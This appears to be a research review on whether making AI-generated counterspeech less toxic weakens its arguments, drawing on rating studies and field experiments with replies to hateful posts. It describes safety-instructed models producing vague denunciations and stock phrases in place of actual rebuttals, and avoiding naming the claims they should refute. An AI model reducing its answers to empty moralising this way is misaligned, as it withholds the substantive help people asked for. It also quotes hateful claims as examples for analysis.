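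The hateful posts came from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Bonaldi and colleagues took the 350 longest posts in an existing dataset and kept those that contained an argument, with at least one premise and a conclusion. They also included 27 posts that they had partly rewritten, for a total of 227 posts. GPT-3.5 extracted the premises and conclusions, and two annotators checked them.

The model was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which as far as the researchers knew had no safety training. They rejected v0.2 because it seemed to have some. Version 0.2 gave unsafe answers to 20 of 113 risky test prompts, compared with 64 for v0.1. With v0.1, they could switch safety on and off by adding or removing one instruction. The instruction, written by Mistral's developers, was to avoid "harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content" and to promote fairness and positivity.

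Seventeen graduate-level volunteers rated the replies from 1 to 5 on four qualities. For cogency, 1 means no relevant reason, 3 means one sound reason, and 5 means several reasons, all sound. Suitableness is highest for a polite reply that defends the group under attack and lowest for one that is hateful or attacks the writer. Informativeness depends on how many correct facts the reply adds. The last three rows of the table show automatic measures of all 1,626 replies.

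| Measure | With safety instruction | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance (1–5) | 3.62 | 3.86 |
| Suitableness (1–5) | 4.59 | 4.59 |
| Informativeness (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Cogency (1–5) | 3.04 | 3.38 |
| Overall human score (0–4) | 2.35 | 2.49 |
| Repetition (lower is better) | 6.92 | 6.81 |
| Safety, OpenAI's moderation tool (0–1) | 0.989 | 0.985 |
| Argument quality, by classifier | 3.86 | 4.00 |

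Of the four qualities people rated, only cogency differed statistically significantly (p = 0.017). A gap of 0.33 would result if one reply in three went from giving one sound reason to giving several, some of them weak. Informativeness was low with or without the instruction, so the replies written without it were better reasoned but contained no more evidence.

In one example, the post called Black people "things" that serve no purpose in the civilised world. With the instruction, Mistral described the statement as "harmful and unethical" and ended with a call for a fairer society. Without it, Mistral wrote that no scientific evidence supports the idea that Black people are uncivilised, and that civilisation comes from culture, reason and cooperation. Neither reply is rude, but only the second disputes the post's claim. Stock phrases such as "it is crucial to" and "we should strive to" were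 about 1.4 times as common with the instruction.

### Telling the model what to answer

Bonaldi and colleagues also varied whether the model had to answer the whole post, its weakest premise or conclusion, its hateful premises or conclusion, or its implied stereotype, which they wrote out as a short statement such as "Immigrants are inferior to whites". The last two columns split the cogency ratings by whether the model had the safety instruction.

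| Part to answer | Relevance | Suitableness | Informativeness | Cogency | Cogency, with | Cogency, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole post | 3.50 | 4.53 | 2.05 | 3.18 | 2.78 | 3.53 |
| Weakest part | 3.64 | 4.61 | 1.95 | 3.13 | 3.03 | 3.22 |
| Hateful part | 3.98 | 4.56 | 2.20 | 3.17 | 3.06 | 3.29 |
| Implied stereotype | 3.87 | 4.66 | 2.33 | 3.38 | 3.27 | 3.48 |

Answering the stereotype got the best ratings on everything except relevance, where answering the hateful part did best. On cogency, answering the hateful part scored no better than answering the whole post (3.17 against 3.18), although Bonaldi and colleagues write that answering either the stereotype or the hateful part always did better.

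With the safety instruction, telling the model to answer the stereotype instead of the whole post raised cogency by half a point. Without the instruction, a narrower focus slightly lowered cogency. The safety instruction lowered cogency by 0.75 points when the model had to answer the whole post (p = 0.014), but by only about 0.2 when the prompt specified which part to answer, and none of those smaller differences was significant.

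Over half of the average loss in cogency came from cases where the model wasn't told what to argue against. A developer who wants to keep a safety instruction may be able to recover most of the lost cogency by naming the stereotype that the reply should rebut, although replies to the stereotype were the most repetitive. This finding needs replication because each of these cogency scores rests on only 31 to 42 ratings.

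### How much weight the ratings can bear

The study tested only one small model from 2023, using a safety instruction rather than safety training. The instruction also went beyond safety by telling the model to avoid "negative" content and promote positivity, which might well make the model less likely to say that a claim is false. An instruction that only prohibited insults and slurs might weaken the arguments much less, but Bonaldi and colleagues did not test one.

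The 285 ratings cover 235 different replies, because two people rated 50 of them. Agreement on those 50 was low to moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.2 to 0.46 depending on the quality being rated. Each volunteer gave about 17 ratings, so the ratings are not fully independent. The p-value for cogency would also be above 0.0125, the strictest threshold for a study that tests four qualities, although cogency was the quality the researchers set out to test.

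Alali and colleagues point out that annotators can struggle to tell the middle values of a rating scale apart, and that researchers often treat the steps as equal. On the cogency scale, going from 2 to 3 replaces a weak reason with a sound one, while going from 3 to 4 adds more reasons. An average counts these different kinds of improvement the same. Cima and colleagues also warn about their own ratings that a third party's opinion of how persuasive a reply seems does not show whether the person who wrote the toxic post would change.

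Other results suggest that the trade-off is not fixed. Rewarding CoARL for low toxicity left its argument-quality score unchanged. In *Perceiving and Countering Hate* (2024), replies that were longer, more empathetic and more positive in tone were also rated more effective. This is only a correlation, and the longer replies may have contained more argument, but it gives no sign that warmth weakens a reply.

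### Toxicity, bluntness, vagueness and refusal

Treating toxicity, bluntness, vagueness and refusal as one thing causes some of the confusion about this trade-off. Toxicity is abuse, such as an insult, a slur or a threat. Bluntness is saying directly that a claim is false or racist. A vague reply would fit almost any hateful post, and a refusal doesn't answer the post at all. Safety measures aim to reduce toxicity, but they can also reduce bluntness and increase vagueness or refusal.

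Suppose someone posts "Jews secretly control the world's governments." The replies below are invented.

| Type | Reply | Toxicity | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | "Only a brain-dead loser would believe that." | High | None |
| Vague | "Hate has no place here. We should all strive for mutual respect." | None | None |
| Blunt but civil | "That's false, and it's antisemitic. Jews disagree about politics as much as anyone, so there is no single plan for them to carry out." | None, though a classifier might disagree | One reason |
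| Evidence-based | "The *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, which made that idea famous, is a forgery. *The Times* showed in 1921 that much of it was copied from a satire about Napoleon III." | None | One reason, with facts a reader can check |

The hostile and vague replies are at opposite ends of the toxicity scale, but both would get the lowest score for cogency. The hostile reply contains no argument, so deleting the insult would leave nothing. The evidence-based reply is limited too, because showing that a famous source is fake does not prove the claim false, though it does remove something that many believers rely on.

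A refusal would also score low on toxicity and contain no argument, though most small models rarely refuse.

Removing harsh words can leave only denunciation, because it is hard to rebut a claim without stating it. A reply denying that Jews control governments has to put "Jews" and "control" in the same sentence, and a reply to a post about migrants and crime has to mention both. Classifiers often give such sentences higher toxicity scores, and a cautious model may avoid them for similar reasons. Replies such as "This is hateful" and "everyone deserves respect" avoid the problem because they don't depend on what the post claims. This would explain Mistral's shift to denunciation, although Bonaldi and colleagues did not test the mechanism.

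Much newer models also produce thin arguments. In *Echoes of Norms* (2026), 52 young adults read hateful posts on a simulated Chinese discussion site and GPT-5 replies in eight styles. They generally found the bot credible, and its replies offered some comfort to users who stay silent. But they often described its reasoning as shallow or "too AI-like", which made it less persuasive and less able to get people to join in.

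Denunciation still has some value. According to the survey *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024), some researchers' definitions require counterspeech to condemn hate explicitly or support its target. A Jewish user who reads the post may be glad that somebody objected, even if they gave no reason, but a reader who wonders whether the claim is true learns nothing from such an objection.

### Evidence-based replies

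Specific evidence may avoid much of the trade-off, because a date, a statistic or a name can strengthen an argument without making it ruder. The best recent test of this is Nath and colleagues' system, which searches the web when a hateful post makes a factual claim.

Turning off the search lowered the system's factuality score from 0.97 to 0.83, while toxicity stayed almost the same (0.016 with the search and 0.017 without). Thirty evaluators compared the full system with Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the same task. They preferred the system's replies 93% of the time for effective argument and 86% for relevance to the post.

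The factuality score is probably biased in the system's favor. A classifier checked each reply against a set of collected evidence, which models without a search could not access, so it could mark a true statement as unsupported if the evidence did not mention it. The human comparison is stronger, but it tests the whole system and can't show how much the evidence contributed.

In the published example, the post said that no Muslims are compatible with any Western society. Llama replied in 17 words that Muslims are diverse, that "integration varies across countries" and that many contribute positively. The researchers reasonably object that this partly concedes the point. Their own system named London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all Muslims. But its reply is 52 words long, and two of its three sentences are generalities about diversity. It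 also describes Khan as having "integrated into Western societies", although he was born in London. Evaluators may have preferred replies like this for their length as well as their evidence.

Kronfeld and colleagues provide some support with a different kind of evidence. When they repeatedly revised a generator's instructions to make its replies more persuasive, scores for toxicity, insults and threats all fell. Whatever caused the drop, trying to make the replies more persuasive did not require making them more hostile.

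Evidence can't rebut every hateful post. In the dataset that Nath and colleagues built, 51% of the 4,784 posts either dehumanise people or express contempt without making a factual claim, and the system does not search for evidence in those cases. To answer a post such as "they disgust me", a model has to give a moral reason, appeal to empathy or say plainly that the post is wrong.

Evidence also has to be accurate. One reply quoted in Bonaldi's thesis says that Britain's National Health Service is "mostly made up of first or second generation immigrants". The reply gives no source for this strong claim, so a hostile reader could easily attack it and ignore the point about how much the health service depends on migrants.

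Researchers disagree about whether counterspeech should use facts at all. Saha and colleagues told CrowdCounter's workers not to write factual replies, following the advice of Benesch and her co-authors. But that advice concerns the person who wrote the hateful post, so it is a much weaker reason to leave out facts if the reply is also meant for undecided bystanders.

### What counterspeakers and targets want

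People who write counterspeech often ask for help with facts. In *Counterspeakers' Perspectives*, Mun, Buerger and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten experienced counterspeakers and surveyed 342 social media users. The most popular of the suggested tools and bots were a bot that posts relevant facts, which 66% liked, and a tool that suggests facts to the user, which 58% thought would be useful. Correcting misinformation was also the most common tactic among people who had written replies (70%), ahead of shaming the poster (36%).

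The survey provides less evidence of what targets want, because almost all the respondents were American, 83% were white and 85% were heterosexual. The experienced counterspeakers worried more about sincerity than about rudeness. One said that if people discover a reply came from a bot, "it loses all credibility". Another doubted that a model could provide the human side of empathy.

Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, came closer to asking targets directly. They held focus groups with five organisations that work on online gender-based violence, one of which brought young survivors. The participants wanted the tone of replies to vary. Those from two of the organisations, including the survivors' group, favoured sarcasm or shaming when replying to someone with a large following. They preferred a kinder reply for a young person at risk of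 radicalisation, one that might prompt reflection, such as asking how he would feel if the target were his sister.

One organisation suggested that a single reply could shut down the perpetrator, support the target, and educate bystanders. Some charities, however, have strict policies against engaging with perpetrators. The survivors' group agreed unanimously that any machine-generated reply should be labelled as such.

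A model trained only to minimise toxicity can't meet these requests, because the right tone depends on facts outside the post. Dinkar and colleagues also reviewed 74 studies and found that counterspeech datasets do not record how many followers the author has or whom the reply is meant for. About 43% of the datasets and studies did not mention which group the hate targeted. The focus groups were small and concerned only one kind of abuse, and nobody tested whether the preferred replies worked. But the focus groups do show that some of the people counterspeech is meant to help would accept a sharper tone than a toxicity filter allows.

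Other targets object to hostility. In responses to a small sample of counterspeech on YouTube, Mathew and colleagues found that members of the targeted communities often opposed hostile replies and asked the writers to stop using hateful language. Some people also complained that a positive tone would never change a hateful person's mind. These views can be compatible, because sarcasm aimed at a powerful person is different from abuse, but neither study shows what most targets prefer.

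### Whether politeness is a fair demand

A Muslim woman who has just read that her family should be deported has good reason to be angry. Asking her to answer calmly, with sources, gives her more work and lets her attacker complain about her tone instead of defending the claim. *More Specificity, More Attention to Social Context* (2018) argues that calls for civility often silence marginalised people this way. On this view, anger is valid and informative, and rules against profanity most affect the people with the most reason to swear. If she replies "How dare you, I was born here", her anger shows other readers that the post hurt someone.

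This is a strong argument against holding targets to a standard of politeness, but it does not apply to a bot that posts in its own name. Nobody has threatened the bot, so an angry reply would not express an injury, and developers silence nobody by keeping it calm. A bot can also repeat the same insult thousands of times, and readers will reasonably hold the platform or charity that runs it responsible. An institution with that much reach has less excuse for abuse than a person who has just been attacked. The bot can still be blunt, and "That is false and racist" is a better reply than a paragraph about mutual respect.

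A tool that drafts replies for the woman herself is the harder case. If it turns her anger into "let's embrace our differences", it imposes the demand for politeness that she could fairly reject. Mun and colleagues warn that too much emphasis on empathy could leave people less room to express real emotions, including negative ones. One of their survey respondents wanted a tool that would write a response "EXACTLY LIKE I WOULD". A drafting tool could be built not to add slurs or threats and still let her choose how angry to sound.

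## What hostile and calm replies do in real conversations

Making a model's replies less toxic matters most if tone changes what people do next. A calm reply might persuade someone to delete a hateful post, or encourage other readers to object. An insult might start a fight, but it might also shame the post's author into leaving. Raters can't determine which of these happens, because the replies aren't addressed to them. Better evidence comes from studies that follow real conversations on social media, and from experiments where researchers reply to hateful posts themselves.

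### Newcomers to Reddit's hate forums

Hickey and colleagues studied people posting for the first time in 104 Reddit forums devoted to racism, misogyny, transphobia and other kinds of hate. They selected those whose first comment contained hate speech and checked whether they later posted in a different thread of the same forum. They did not count further posts in the original thread, because someone who stays to argue with a critic may still never return to the forum.

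To find counterspeech, the researchers gave each comment and its first reply to a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.3 five times and accepted any label that came up at least four times. Hand checks confirmed 81% of the replies labelled as counterspeech.

Simply comparing newcomers who received counterspeech with those who didn't would be misleading, because people choose whom to answer. They may be more likely to challenge a vicious comment in a busy thread, and the person who wrote it may be more committed to the forum than most newcomers. Hickey and colleagues used matching to reduce this problem. They described each newcomer with 13 features, including the meaning and sentiment of the comment, its position in the thread, how busy the thread was, and how active the user had been elsewhere on Reddit. From these features, a statistical model estimated each newcomer's probabilities of receiving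 counterspeech, another kind of reply, or no reply. An algorithm then grouped newcomers to the same forum into sets of three with similar probabilities but different outcomes.

In one of the 16,513 sets of three newcomers, all three had complained about women or feminism. One got no reply, another got "Absolutely agree", and the third got "That's a bit of a generalization, don't you think?"

Much of the counterspeech was less polite than that. One reply was just "ok incel". On average, counterspeech scored 88% higher for toxicity than ordinary replies in the same forums, with or without quotations and slurs, but lower than hateful replies.

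Newcomers who received counterspeech were 2.0 percentage points less likely to post in another thread (p = 0.001). Those who received a hateful reply, which in these forums often signals agreement, were 3.1 points more likely to do so.

The toxicity of the counterspeech had no significant link to whether newcomers left. For counterspeech that scored below 0.7 for toxicity, Hickey and colleagues again found a fall of 2.0 points. For counterspeech above 0.7, they estimated a rise of 12.7 points, but with wide uncertainty (p = 0.13, implying a 95% confidence interval from roughly −4 to +29 points). Hostile counterspeech might therefore work as well as the civil kind, or it might keep many newcomers in the forum.

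Other versions of the analysis gave the opposite result. With looser criteria for labelling replies, more toxic replies of any kind were associated with more newcomers leaving. When the researchers counted the threads each newcomer joined over four weeks, more toxic counterspeech was associated with fewer threads.

An earlier analysis from the same research group also found hostile replies more effective. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit* (Lee, 2024), a University of Southern California news article, describes a study of 25 banned forums in which hostile counterspeech made newcomers about 10% more likely to leave, while polite counterspeech did little or nothing. The 2026 paper covered four times as many forums and found a clear link for civil counterspeech but none for hostile counterspeech. Because the results differ so much between analyses, they are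 a poor basis for recommending either tone.

### What matching cannot rule out

Matching balances only the features that researchers measure. Suppose counterspeakers can sense which newcomers are just passing through and prefer to answer them because they seem easier to reach. Those newcomers would have left anyway, but the analysis would attribute their leaving to counterspeech. If counterspeakers instead mostly challenge the people who seem most dangerous, the true effect could be larger than 2.0 points.

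The comparison between hostile and civil counterspeech is even weaker. Hickey and colleagues built their sets to compare newcomers who received counterspeech with those who didn't, so the sets don't pair a newcomer who got a rude reply with a similar one who got a polite reply. A particularly obnoxious comment could both provoke an insult and come from someone who is unlikely to leave. One of the 13 features, the comment's score (upvotes minus downvotes), could also cause problems because it was recorded when an archive collected the comment, which may have been after the reply had influenced other users' votes.

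Hickey and colleagues could not tell whether the newcomers who stopped posting had changed their minds, kept reading in silence or moved to a more welcoming site. The effect may also be limited to newcomers, because counterspeech had no significant overall effect on people posting for the second or third time, though those samples were a half and a third of the original size.

### Toxic replies and toxic follow-ups

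Tone was more clearly linked to what happened in the original thread. The more toxic a reply to a newcomer was, the more likely it was to receive a toxic response, whether it was counterspeech, hate speech or another kind of reply.

We would expect that pattern if hostility provokes hostility, but some of it could have other causes. An inflammatory subject will draw rude replies and rude responses even if neither causes the other. A thread about a particular slur may also get high Perspective scores throughout because people keep repeating the word. Hickey and colleagues write that toxic counterspeech draws more hostility from hateful users, but they counted toxic responses from anyone, including other counterspeakers.

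Counterspeech with low toxicity was also more likely to get a toxic response than equally mild hate speech or other replies. Even polite disagreement apparently annoys people in a hate forum.

A study of another platform, German Twitter, gives more support to calm replies. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analysed more than 130,000 discussions over four years, starting at the peak of the migrant crisis in 2015. Simple opinions, not necessarily backed by facts but free of insults, were followed by the least hate and toxicity, whether measured across pairs of tweets, whole discussions or daily totals. Sarcasm could also help, especially when organised extremist groups were present. These results are also observational, and people may be more likely to offer a plain opinion in a discussion that is already fairly calm.

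### Experiments with empathy and warnings

Random assignment removes the bias that arises when people choose whom to answer. In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* (2021), Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues randomly assigned 1,350 English-speaking Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic tweets to receive either a reply or, as a control group, nothing. Most of the users assigned a reply received it within a day of their tweet. The replies came from accounts that the researchers ran and had filled with neutral posts.

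The empathetic replies pointed out that such language hurts the people it describes. The warnings reminded users that friends and family could see the tweet. The humorous replies were pictures of animals with captions such as "It's time to stop tweeting".

Users in the empathy group were 8.4 percentage points more likely than the control group to delete the original tweet (p = 0.009). Over the next four weeks, they posted 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets on average (p = 0.056) and about 92 fewer tweets of any kind (p = 0.039). Humour and warnings had no consistent effect.

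The team's summary, Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*, leads with the finding that users posted around a third fewer hateful tweets. The evidence for an effect on deletion is stronger. Xenophobic tweets did not fall significantly as a share of users' tweets, so the empathetic reply may have made some people tweet less in general. Correcting for the number of outcomes raised even the p-value for deletion to 0.053, though a joint test across four outcomes still found an effect of empathy (p = 0.017).

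Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, followed this up with 2,102 users, mostly in the United States. They tried three ways of encouraging a user to see the other side:

- imagining being a member of the group and reading the tweet
- remembering the last time someone attacked them on Twitter, and comparing the two experiences
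- hearing that a friend or colleague from the group had received similar tweets and found them hurtful

A fourth message simply expressed disapproval, telling the user that they shouldn't use such language.

| Outcome | No reply | Disapproval | Any of the three perspective messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the tweet | 5.1% | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| Xenophobic share of later tweets | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
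| Likes on the original tweet | 1.98 | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Retweets of the original tweet | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The perspective messages significantly increased deletion (p = 0.003, or 0.012 after correction), by one extra deletion for every 28 replies. Neither type of message significantly reduced the share of xenophobic tweets. The perspective messages also did not differ significantly from disapproval on deletion, so the experiment shows that these polite replies work a little better than not replying, but not that empathy is the reason.

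Gennaro and colleagues read the 418 responses that users sent to the counterspeech and classed only 13 as apologetic and 225 as neutral. In the other 180, users repeated their xenophobic claims or attacked the account that sent the counterspeech, even though all its messages had been polite.

### When tailored replies backfired

These early experiments used messages that people had written in advance. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested whether a language model could do better by responding to the content of each post. In June and July 2024 they randomly assigned 2,664 users of X (formerly Twitter) to one of five groups. Two groups received a fixed message, one appealing to empathy and the other warning of consequences. Two more received replies that Llama-3 70B had written for each post, one group getting empathetic replies and the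 other warnings. The last group received nothing.

| Reply | Deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity of the user's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Fixed empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Fixed warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Tailored empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Tailored warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

Only the fixed warning worked significantly better than silence, reducing hateful posts by about one per user (p = 0.022). Users who received tailored empathy were significantly less likely to delete their post (p = 0.035), and fixed empathy had nearly the same effect (p = 0.055). No reply significantly changed the toxicity of users' later posts compared with silence.

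The model's tailored replies did significantly worse than the fixed ones in two further comparisons. Tailored warnings led to 0.84 more hateful posts than fixed warnings (p = 0.032), and tailored empathy led to a larger increase in toxicity than fixed empathy (p = 0.048). The raw gap in toxicity was almost 7 points, but it fell to 2.8 after adjusting for users' behaviour before the reply.

The experiment by Bär and colleagues is good evidence that tailored replies had no large benefit, but weaker evidence that they backfired. Of the 18 comparisons in the main analysis, four had p-values below 0.05 and none was below 0.02. About one in 20 would fall below 0.05 by chance, and none of the four would remain significant after a simple correction for 18 tests. If the groups were about equal in size, the difference in deletion between tailored empathy and no reply is roughly 20 users against 38.

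Toxicity can't explain Llama-3's poor results. The prompts asked for a respectful, constructive tone without confrontational language, and the researchers checked the tone of the replies. Bär and colleagues suspect that users recognised the text as machine-written and felt deceived or resisted it, but they did not ask the users.

The generic warnings may have been blunter than Llama-3's, which could also explain part of their advantage. The paper's example of a generic warning opens with "This is hate speech!", which is civil but direct. In a survey of 500 people, participants were equally likely to recognise the human-written and machine-written messages as warnings, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because people can recognise a message as a warning even if it has little force.

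### Why the effect of empathy changed

The three experiments disagree most clearly about whether an empathetic reply makes people delete a hateful post.

| Experiment | Period | Change in deletion compared with no reply |
|---|---|---|
| Hangartner and colleagues | Winter 2020–21 | +8.4 points |
| Gennaro and colleagues | Winter 2021–22 | +3.6 points |
| Bär and colleagues, fixed messages | Summer 2024 | −2.6 points |
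| Bär and colleagues, tailored messages | Summer 2024 | −2.9 points |

Bär and colleagues point to changes in the platform. After the first two experiments, Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) and loosened its moderation. Hickey and colleagues cite research showing that hate speech there then rose by 50%. A user who sees hateful posts everywhere has less reason to feel embarrassed about writing one. Premium subscribers, whose posts X promotes, reacted worse to the empathetic messages than other users did.

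The experiments also differed in their search terms, wording and mix of users, so the platform may not fully explain the change. Still, the change makes it hard to accept what *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content* (2025) claims, that empathy is a "uniquely effective tool" against hate speech. The same review describes a Reddit experiment in which a bot's reminders of social norms reduced verbal aggression more than empathy did.

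### Tailored replies that raters found persuasive

Cima and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about tailoring. About 4,800 Mechanical Turk workers rated replies that several versions of Llama 2 had written to toxic comments from political forums on Reddit. Among other things, the workers judged how likely each reply was to persuade the commenter to return and behave more civilly.

The baseline model received only the toxic comment. When the prompt also included the preceding messages and ten of the user's earlier posts, workers judged the replies significantly more adequate and more likely to persuade the commenter. For a second group of workers, who could also read some of the context, the significant improvement in apparent persuasiveness came from adding the preceding messages without the earlier posts.

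The four fine-tuned versions did worse than the baseline on almost everything, although their replies seemed more human. Most of these replies were civil, but they read like ordinary conversation rather than attempts to moderate. In the two versions where this was most common, 81% and 91% of replies contained no request, instruction or appeal to a norm. A toxicity filter would let nearly all of these replies through.

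These findings are compatible with the results from X because Bär and colleagues recorded what hateful users did after receiving a reply, while Cima and colleagues asked strangers to guess how someone else would react.

The two papers also use "generic" differently. Bär and colleagues call a reply generic if it is a fixed message that ignores the post, and contextualised if a model writes it after reading the post. Cima and colleagues' generic baseline is roughly the second kind. The two studies' findings can therefore both be true. Bär and colleagues found no benefit from letting a model read the post, and Cima and colleagues found that a model which already reads the post seems more persuasive when it also has the surrounding conversation.

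The paid workers and the users on X also had different reasons to care who wrote the reply. The replies the workers rated highest seemed the most artificial. A worker may well appreciate a clear, slightly mechanical appeal for civility, but a user on X could see it as a lecture from a machine and be put off. Testing this would require sending the highest-rated replies to real users.

### Has anyone assigned hostility at random?

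None of the three field experiments included a hostile reply. They compared different kinds of polite messages with one another and with silence, so their results can't show whether an insult would have done better or worse. The ratings from Cima and colleagues can't show this either. Workers found angry replies less persuasive than others, but no reply they rated scored above 0.41 for toxicity on Perspective, and the researchers did not assign anger at random.

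The closest test is an online experiment in *Tackling hate speech online* (Jia and Schumann, 2025), which examined how 250 adults in the UK reacted to four types of counterspeech: abusing the person who had posted the hate speech, educating that person, calling on others to intervene and changing the subject. Overall, counterspeech did not affect what participants said they would do about hate speech, except that changing the subject made them more inclined to ignore it. The sample is small for comparing four types of reply, and intentions stated in a survey predict online behaviour poorly. The experiment also measured bystanders' reactions, so it can't show how abuse affects the person who receives it.

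*Echoes of Norms* also varied tone, combining a positive or negative tone with two kinds of sentence and two kinds of strategy to produce eight styles of reply. But a reply can have a negative tone without being abusive, and the participants already opposed hate speech.

There seems to be no experiment that randomly varied the toxicity of replies to real hateful users, presumably because researchers would have to insult strangers, which few ethics committees would allow. A platform could avoid this problem by randomly choosing some users who have drafted a hostile reply and suggesting that they reword it. Users would write any insults themselves, and the experiment would only reduce how many were sent. Hickey and colleagues propose such prompts to improve counterspeech, but comparing conversations with and without the prompts would also show how tone affects them.

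### Authors, bystanders and the targeted group

Replies have only small effects on the people who post hate, even in the favourable studies. In the experiment by Gennaro and colleagues, more than 90% of users left their tweet up after receiving a perspective message, and those who deleted theirs may have been embarrassed rather than persuaded.

Bystanders may be easier to influence. The tweets that Gennaro and colleagues answered with perspective messages received about half as many likes as those they left alone (0.91 versus 1.98; p = 0.040, or 0.080 after correction). Deleted tweets counted as having no likes, but the extra deletions would explain only about 0.07 likes of the difference, unless users mainly deleted their most popular tweets. Fewer likes could in turn affect the author, since newcomers to the Reddit forums were more likely to keep posting when their comments scored higher.

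The Dangerous Speech Project's *Research Review* reports a similar result from a Slovak study of more than 7,500 Facebook comments about Roma people. Counterspeech made other users more likely to post in support of Roma, but did not change the behaviour of those posting the abuse. In another study the review covers, people who had seen civil comments were more willing to join a discussion than people who had seen uncivil ones, and were more civil when they did. Those comments were not counterspeech, but the result is a reason to keep replies civil for the sake of readers.

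None of the three field experiments measured how the targeted group felt. According to *Too civil to care?*, targets tend to take bystanders' silence as agreement with the hate. A reply that clearly opposes the post could therefore help them even if the post's author ignores it.

### De-escalation as a goal

Researchers who train models to minimise predicted incivility treat a quiet conversation as a success. Evidence from real conversations supports avoiding insults, because toxic replies tend to draw toxic responses and no study reliably shows that hostility drives more people away.

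This evidence gives less support to making fewer hostile replies the main goal. Even mild counterspeech in hate forums drew more toxic responses than other mild replies, so a model could reduce incivility by objecting less. The perspective messages on Twitter increased deletions, although 43% of the responses to counterspeech in that experiment were defiant or hostile. A reward based only on the next few comments would score many of those exchanges as failures.

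Developers could more safely use de-escalation to choose between replies that oppose the post equally clearly. They would also need to track whether authors delete their posts or return, whether other readers join in, and whether members of the targeted group feel supported.
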